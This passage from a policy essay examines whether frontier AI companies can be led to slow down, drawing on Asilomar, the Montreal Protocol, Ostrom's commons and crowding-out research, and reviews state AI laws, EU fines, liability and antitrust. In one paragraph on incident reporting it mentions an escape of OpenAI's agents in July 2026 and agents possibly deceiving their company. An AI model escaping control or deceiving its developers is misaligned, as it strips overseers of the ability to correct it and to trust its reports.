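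Anthropic's lobbying is better evidence. In June 2026, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed that a federal law override state rules on the specific safety matters it covered. In October, according to Tech Trenches, a leaked draft bill showed what Anthropic had been pitching to Congress. Under the draft, only the Commerce Department could have asked a judge to halt a model, and only over an imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage or killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The draft would also have overridden state incident-reporting rules. Two days after the first report of the draft, an Anthropic policy lead said the company would change the section on state rules.

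By the end of November Amodei was arguing that federal law should be a minimum and that states should usually be free to go further. He now favoured stricter regulation than he had in June, perhaps because he had become more worried or because the leak had embarrassed the company. The leaked draft supports the suspicion that Anthropic wanted milder rules than its public warnings implied, and the company's next bill will show whether that has changed.

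The charge that safety rules protect incumbents comes mostly from smaller companies and their supporters. According to Freedom Bunker, Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded the AI video company Argil, argues that companies with many lawyers would write the rules and then keep others out. He also complains that Amodei says nothing about how to control the officials who could shut a model down.

Some of Amodei's proposals would be hardest on challengers. If audits and embedded evaluators cost each company $100 million a year, that would be about 0.3% of Anthropic's revenue at its rate for the first half of 2026, but 10% for a challenger with $1 billion in revenue. The rules would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, so Argil itself might never have to follow them. A company trying to catch up with Anthropic would take on the extra costs as it reached the frontier.

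The proposed waiting period would have the opposite effect, because it applies to models that greatly advance the frontier. The leaders would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using such a model to build the next one, while a company well behind them could carry on and close the gap. A firm that only wanted to protect its lead would ask for the audits without the wait. It might still propose both if it expected Congress to pass only the audits, but Anthropic has also started a short wait of its own, which none of its rivals has to match.

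Concern for humanity is the hardest motive to confirm, because doing so requires ruling out the other explanations. None of them accounts very well for Anthropic holding back Mythos for four months or refusing to give in to the Pentagon. In January 2027 Anthropic has to decide whether its next model is safe enough to train. If its security is still not good enough and Google has taken the lead, waiting longer would hurt Anthropic far more than the first six weeks did, and Amodei has said the company would wait.

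## What has produced restraint in other fields and what AI law requires

Anthropic will make its January decision alone. Biologists faced a similar choice in 1974 and together stopped some of their most promising experiments, and conscience had a lot to do with it. It played a fairly small part in the years after 1987, when governments and chemical companies gave up the gases that were destroying the ozone layer.

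### How biologists agreed to stop

Scientists make recombinant DNA by joining DNA from different organisms. In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Another researcher, Robert Pollack, phoned him to object that the bacteria might escape and spread cancer. Berg postponed the experiment, although nobody could have forced him to. He still joined the DNA in a test tube and later shared a Nobel Prize, so his restraint harmed his career less than he might have feared.

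By 1974 the technique was spreading to other laboratories. In July Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to postpone two kinds of experiment: giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and inserting DNA from animal viruses. Berg later wrote that everyone complied. In February 1975 about 140 people met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, and agreed that most of the work could resume with precautions that matched the estimated danger. The riskiest experiments would need sealed laboratories and bacteria too weak to survive outside them. The US National Institutes of Health, which funded much of the research, turned these ideas into rules in 1976.

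The pause delayed certain experiments at each laboratory by about seven months, and since everyone stopped, nobody fell behind. The researchers also had selfish reasons to comply. They and their staff would have caught any infection first, lawyers at Asilomar warned them that they could be sued, and many feared that Congress would impose worse restrictions. Few laboratories could do the work, and their members knew one another. But selfish reasons don't explain why Berg stopped in 1971, or why he and his colleagues drew public attention to a danger that hardly anyone else had noticed.

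Restraint became harder once there was money in the field. Herbert Boyer, who had signed the letter, co-founded the biotechnology company Genentech in 1976, and several teams began racing to make human insulin in bacteria. In 1977 a laboratory in San Francisco used a piece of bacterial DNA that the National Institutes of Health had not yet approved. Its researchers said they destroyed the results and started again. The rules forced a Harvard team to take its work to a high-security laboratory in England. They did not cover Genentech's artificial gene, and Genentech won the race. Berg wrote in 2008 that scientists should agree on rules early, because it would be too late once corporate researchers dominated a field.

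AI companies are well past that point. The moratorium is also weak evidence that restraint prevented a disaster, because the experiments turned out to be much safer than people had feared. James Watson, another signatory, came to think the letter had been a mistake. The moratorium does show that competitors can all stop for a few months when the request is narrow and nobody expects to lose a lot of money.

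### How protecting the ozone layer came to pay

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are gases that companies used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. In 1974 two chemists warned that these gases could destroy the ozone layer, which shields people from ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer. DuPont, the largest producer, promised to stop making them if reputable evidence showed a health hazard, and then spent years arguing that the evidence was too weak.

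DuPont could make substitutes for CFCs, but they cost more, and customers would not pay extra while CFCs remained on sale. A worldwide ban would create a market for the substitutes and bind DuPont's foreign rivals too. In 1986 the company publicly supported international limits. In the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments agreed to halve their use of CFCs. In early March 1988, DuPont refused three senators' request to stop making them. Later that month, after a scientific panel reported new evidence of ozone loss, the company announced that it would phase out CFCs, which brought in only about 2% of its revenue.

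The treaty was also in the United States' own interest. The Environmental Protection Agency estimated that cutting CFCs would cost the country about $21 billion and bring benefits of about $1.4 trillion, mostly by preventing deaths from skin cancer, even if no other country joined. The exact benefit figure means little because it covers more than a century, but the gap is so wide that the United States was not in a prisoner's dilemma.

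Other countries had more reason to stay out, so the treaty barred its members from trading in CFCs with non-members, and later from buying products that contained them. Suppose a country gains 4 points by staying out but loses 1 point for each member that refuses to trade with it. It does better to stay out when there are three members and to join when there are five, and each country that joins increases the loss for those still outside. The treaty was to take effect only once countries responsible for two-thirds of the world's consumption had ratified it, so the first to ratify wouldn't be bound alone.

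The Montreal Protocol's trade measures were harsh on poor countries that had done little of the damage to the ozone layer. The treaty gave developing countries ten extra years to comply, and from 1990 a fund paid the additional costs of switching away from ozone-depleting chemicals. China and India joined only after governments had agreed to create the fund. Every member of the United Nations has since joined, and the ozone layer is slowly recovering.

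Cheating was also hard to hide. In 2018 researchers reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising for several years. Others traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions soon fell again. The researchers had found the cheating by sampling the air, without entering any factories. Nobody can detect a dangerous training run this way, because a data centre looks much the same from outside whatever it is computing.

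AI companies have no equivalent of DuPont's substitutes, since a safer product that earned as much as the next frontier model would already be on sale. Advanced chips could serve as a trade measure if only countries that joined a treaty could buy them. But *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that members of Congress want to ban sales of the most advanced chips to China permanently. A ban that stayed in place whatever China did would give China no reason to slow down.

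### Villages that kept their pastures

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied communities that had managed shared pastures, forests and irrigation canals for generations. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), she argued that people who share a pasture can often keep it from being ruined without a government taking it over or an owner fencing it off. In the Swiss village of Törbel, a rule from 1517 forbade anyone to send more cows to the shared alp than he could feed through the winter. Neighbours could see how much hay a man had, and the official who collected the fines kept half of them, so he had a selfish reason to enforce the rule.

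Ostrom found eight principles that the lasting arrangements tended to share. AI developers meet some of them better than others:

| Ostrom's principle | Leading AI developers |
|---|---|
| **Clear boundaries around the users and the resource** | Partly met: few companies can afford frontier models |
| **Rules that suit local conditions** | No agreed limit on capability or speed |
| **Users can help to change the rules** | Met for the companies, but not for the public |
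| **Monitors who answer to the users** | Beginning, with embedded evaluators |
| **Penalties that start small and rise** | Only for breaking disclosure and safety-plan rules |
| **Cheap ways to settle disputes** | None between companies |
| **A government that lets users organise** | In doubt because of antitrust law |
| **Several layers of organisation for large systems** | Some state and national rules, but no global body that sets limits |

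Michael Cox, Gwen Arnold and Sergio Villamayor Tomás reviewed 91 studies of the principles in 2010 and found them well supported. They also split three of the principles in two, for instance separating knowing who may use a pasture from knowing where it ends. The evidence is less conclusive than one would expect from 91 studies, because researchers choose which communities to study, and a community that already gets along may find it easier to write good rules. Most of the cases were also small and local.

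AI developers share two advantages with Ostrom's villagers, since they are few and deal with one another year after year. But they lack a visible measure like the pile of hay. They also lack a strong reason to want one. Villagers who overgrazed their alp went hungry, while much of the damage from AI would fall on people outside the industry.

### When a fine becomes a price

Penalties can replace a moral reason for good behaviour instead of adding to it. Economists call this crowding out. In *A Fine Is a Price* (2000), Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini studied ten day-care centres in Haifa where parents sometimes arrived late and left a teacher waiting. After four weeks of observation, six of the centres began fining parents 10 shekels (less than $3) for being more than ten minutes late. Late arrivals at these centres roughly doubled. When the centres dropped the fine three months later, the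 parents kept arriving late. Lateness changed little at the four centres that never introduced a fine.

The usual explanation is that parents had felt guilty about keeping a teacher waiting, and the fine let them pay for the extra time instead. Gneezy and Rustichini also suggested an explanation that doesn't depend on guilt. Parents may have feared that a centre would take serious action against habitual latecomers, and learned from the small fine that it wouldn't. Either explanation would account for their behaviour after the fine ended, and with only ten centres, the study can't distinguish between them.

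In another experiment the same year, Gneezy and Rustichini had school pupils collect money for charity. Pupils who received 1% of what they raised collected about a third less than pupils who received nothing. Pupils who received 10% made up most of that difference but still collected less than the unpaid pupils.

Samuel Bowles and Sandra Polanía-Reyes surveyed 50 experiments in 2012 and found that crowding out was common but not inevitable. It tends to happen when an incentive suggests distrust, makes people feel controlled, or turns a moral question into a commercial one. Incentives can also strengthen moral motives. In some public-goods games, free riders who are fined by other players feel ashamed in addition to losing money.

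This is a reason to avoid small fines with a known maximum for AI companies. California and New York both cap the penalty for a large developer's first violation at $1 million. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic took in that much revenue about every 16 minutes. The day-care fine was about 0.7% of a month's fees, while $1 million was less than 0.04% of Anthropic's monthly revenue. If an employee argues that the company must report an accident because it owes the public the truth, someone could reply that staying silent costs at most $1 million.

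A fine deters a company that cares only about profit only if the fine multiplied by the chance of paying it exceeds the gain from breaking the rule. Suppose skipping a month of safety work would raise Anthropic's revenue for a month by 5%, or about $136 million, at no extra cost, and its chance of getting caught is 50%. The fine would have to be above $272 million. A company probably has less guilt to crowd out than a parent does, so the bigger problem with a $1 million fine is that it is too small. Crowding out matters more for the company's staff, many of whom took the job for moral reasons. A public lawsuit accusing the company of deceiving people may affect them more than the money does, because it doesn't present the violation as something the company can buy.

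### Disclosure, audits and whistleblowers

At the start of December 2026, the main measures stood as follows:

| Measure | Main effect on motives | Status |
|---|---|---|
| **California's SB 53** | Protects some people who speak up, and makes safety plans enforceable | In force since January 2026 |
| **New York's RAISE Act** | Reassures rivals slightly, through faster incident reports | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |
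| **Illinois's SB 315** | Reassures rivals, through independent audits | Takes effect 1 January 2027, with audits from 2028 |
| **EU fines on general-purpose AI** | Raise the cost of racing | Available since August 2026 |
| **Liability for harm** | Raises the cost of racing, up to what a company can pay | Existing law, with few tests involving frontier AI |
| **Antitrust law** | Makes it riskier to seek reassurance by agreement | Companies have asked for an exemption |
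| **White House accord** | Offers weak reassurance | Voluntary, signed in September 2026 |

None of the three state laws limits how fast a company may advance. According to AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a developer of frontier models with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk and then follow it. This gives the state's attorney general, an outsider, some power to enforce the company's published promises. But the company writes the plan and may weaken it if it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days. A company that promises more also risks more fines, so a cautious lawyer might advise it to promise less.

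SB 53 is more useful to employees. A developer may not punish a safety employee for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible colleague about a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. If the employee shows that her report contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. These protections make it less risky for employees to act on their conscience, so they don't need to be as brave as Daniel Kokotajlo was when he risked $1.7 million.

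These protections cover only employees responsible for managing the risk of serious incidents, and they don't cover talking to the public. This part of the law would not have protected Jacob Coxon for his thread on X. An analysis by the California State Assembly shows that lawmakers removed contractors from the protections and cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million. Judging by its headings, New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (New York State Senate, 2026) has no section on whistleblowers. Connecticut has passed a narrower measure on whistleblowers and internal reporting, according to Tam's *Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*.

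Reporting rules could reassure rivals about one another's accidents, but California's rules have large gaps. A loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it kills or injures somebody. The escape of OpenAI's agents in July 2026 would therefore not count as a loss of control, though it might count if the agents had deceived the company in a way that clearly raised the risk of catastrophe. The state also keeps individual reports confidential, so rivals would see only an anonymised yearly summary.

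New York will require reports within 72 hours, compared with California's 15 days (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*). Its maximum fine rises to $3 million for later violations, and only the attorney general can sue (New York State Senate, *Section 1427 Violations*, 2026). The attorney general announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit on 17 November (National Law Review, *New York RAISE Act*). A large developer must also file a disclosure statement before it may operate in the state. The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day (New York State Senate, *Section 1428 Large frontier developer disclosure*, 2026), roughly what Anthropic earns in a second.

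Illinois goes further with a law that Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes as a move from companies' own reports to independent verification. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 7 July 2026, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI*. The engrossed bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, requires a yearly audit by a firm with no financial interest in the developer. The developer may not make the auditor's fee depend on the result, and must publish the report with its secrets removed. The signed law may differ in detail from this version.

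An honest audit would reassure conditional cooperators somewhat, but the auditor checks only whether the company followed its own plan and the disclosure rules. A company with a weak plan could pass every year, and its rivals would still not know how advanced its unreleased models were. Audits would reassure conditional cooperators much more if every company had to meet the same standard.

Congress could strengthen these rules or override some of them. Anthropic's leaked draft bill would override some state laws on disclosure and outside evaluation, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). Lau and colleagues report that Representative Lori Trahan is rewriting a rival bill, the FRONTIER Act, to override only weaker state laws and to require audits of recursive self-improvement. The Democrats won both houses in November and take control in January.

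### European fines and liability

The European Union's AI Act allows much larger penalties. The European Commission can fine the provider of a general-purpose AI model up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $33 billion in revenue, 3% is about $1 billion, compared with $272 million in the earlier example. The Commission can also order a company to restrict or withdraw a model. Providers of the most capable models must assess and reduce large-scale risks, so a company that ignored an obvious danger in order to keep racing could face a serious fine. The expected penalty still depends on how often the Commission uses its powers, and imposing the maximum fine would be a political decision as well as a legal one, since the leading developers are American.

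Liability makes a company pay for harm after it happens, which in theory gives the company the right incentive to prevent it without officials having to set limits. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) reports that a White House task force is considering how existing liability laws could apply to AI companies. The Federal Trade Commission is separately investigating several of these companies for unfair or deceptive practices.

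The theory fails for the largest disasters. Suppose a company worth $1.5 trillion plans a launch with a 1% chance of causing $100 billion of harm. The company could pay for that harm, so it should treat the risk as a $1 billion cost. If the launch instead has a 0.1% chance of causing $10 trillion of harm, the expected harm rises to $10 billion, but the company can lose at most $1.5 trillion, so its expected loss is only $1.5 billion. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil has proposed punitive damages for smaller accidents that could easily have been catastrophes. This would make a company pay for the risk before a catastrophe that could destroy the company or leave no one alive to sue it.

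### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page accord with President Trump. The signatories agreed to monitor their models, have an internal team and an outside auditor check the safeguards, and put a committee of independent directors in charge. Microsoft's chief executive attended but didn't sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

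Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it creates no new legal duties (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). It also names no common auditor or testing method (Business Standard, *US AI accord*). Each company can therefore choose its own auditor and test, which makes it hard for rivals to compare the results. The crowding-out research gives one reason not to dismiss the accord entirely, since a public promise with no fine attached leaves intact the moral reason for keeping it. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and these meetings may be worth more than the promises if the companies can legally discuss what matters.

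### When rivals may not agree to slow down

Antitrust law forbids competitors from making agreements that unreasonably restrict trade, such as cement makers agreeing to produce less so they can charge more. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that a court could likewise treat an agreement to slow AI development as a deal to restrict output or innovation, and that existing exceptions for joint research give only partial protection.

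Six days after Amodei published his essay calling for a slowdown, four AI chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Musk's AI company. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reports that the plaintiffs treat the executives' public replies to the essay as evidence of a deal that would make subscriptions worth less. They don't object to any company slowing down by itself. The plaintiffs may struggle to prove an agreement, because publicly agreeing that everyone ought to slow down is very different from contracting to do so.

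If AI companies did agree to slow down, their good intentions might not make the agreement legal. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled that engineers could not defend an agreement not to compete on price by arguing that competition itself was dangerous. The engineers had said that cheap bids would lead to unsafe buildings. Loupia (2026), in *Les géants de l’IA veulent ralentir*, recalls a European case against carmakers. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond what the law required. That agreement left the public with dirtier air, while a genuine AI slowdown would be meant to make people safer. But an AI company could call an agreement a safety measure when it mainly wanted to save money.

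AI companies have asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad antitrust exemption, a request the Trump administration called "moat-digging" (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Senators also tried to add an exemption to the annual defence bill (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*). Altman has said companies needn't wait for an exemption before they start making AI safer (Tom's Hardware, *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*). In mid-November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) was still asking contributors whether safety cooperation needed any special protection.

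Altman is partly right. Companies can share many safety methods under existing law, and American courts generally allow rivals to act alike if each decides for itself. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two firms can keep a truce without a contract by watching and responding to each other. But in practice, each company would want to know what its rivals were training and when they would stop, and exchanging those details could look like evidence of a secret agreement. Official guidance might help, but American agencies withdrew their guidelines on cooperation between competitors in December 2024 and had not replaced them by July 2026, according to aicentral's *The “Safety” Cartel*.

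A broad antitrust exemption would be a mistake, because the companies could also use it to keep prices high or shut out challengers. A narrower one could cover only pauses that a government agency had approved in advance, with published conditions for ending them. If Congress imposed the waiting period that Amodei wants, the companies would not need an exemption, because they would not have made an agreement with one another.
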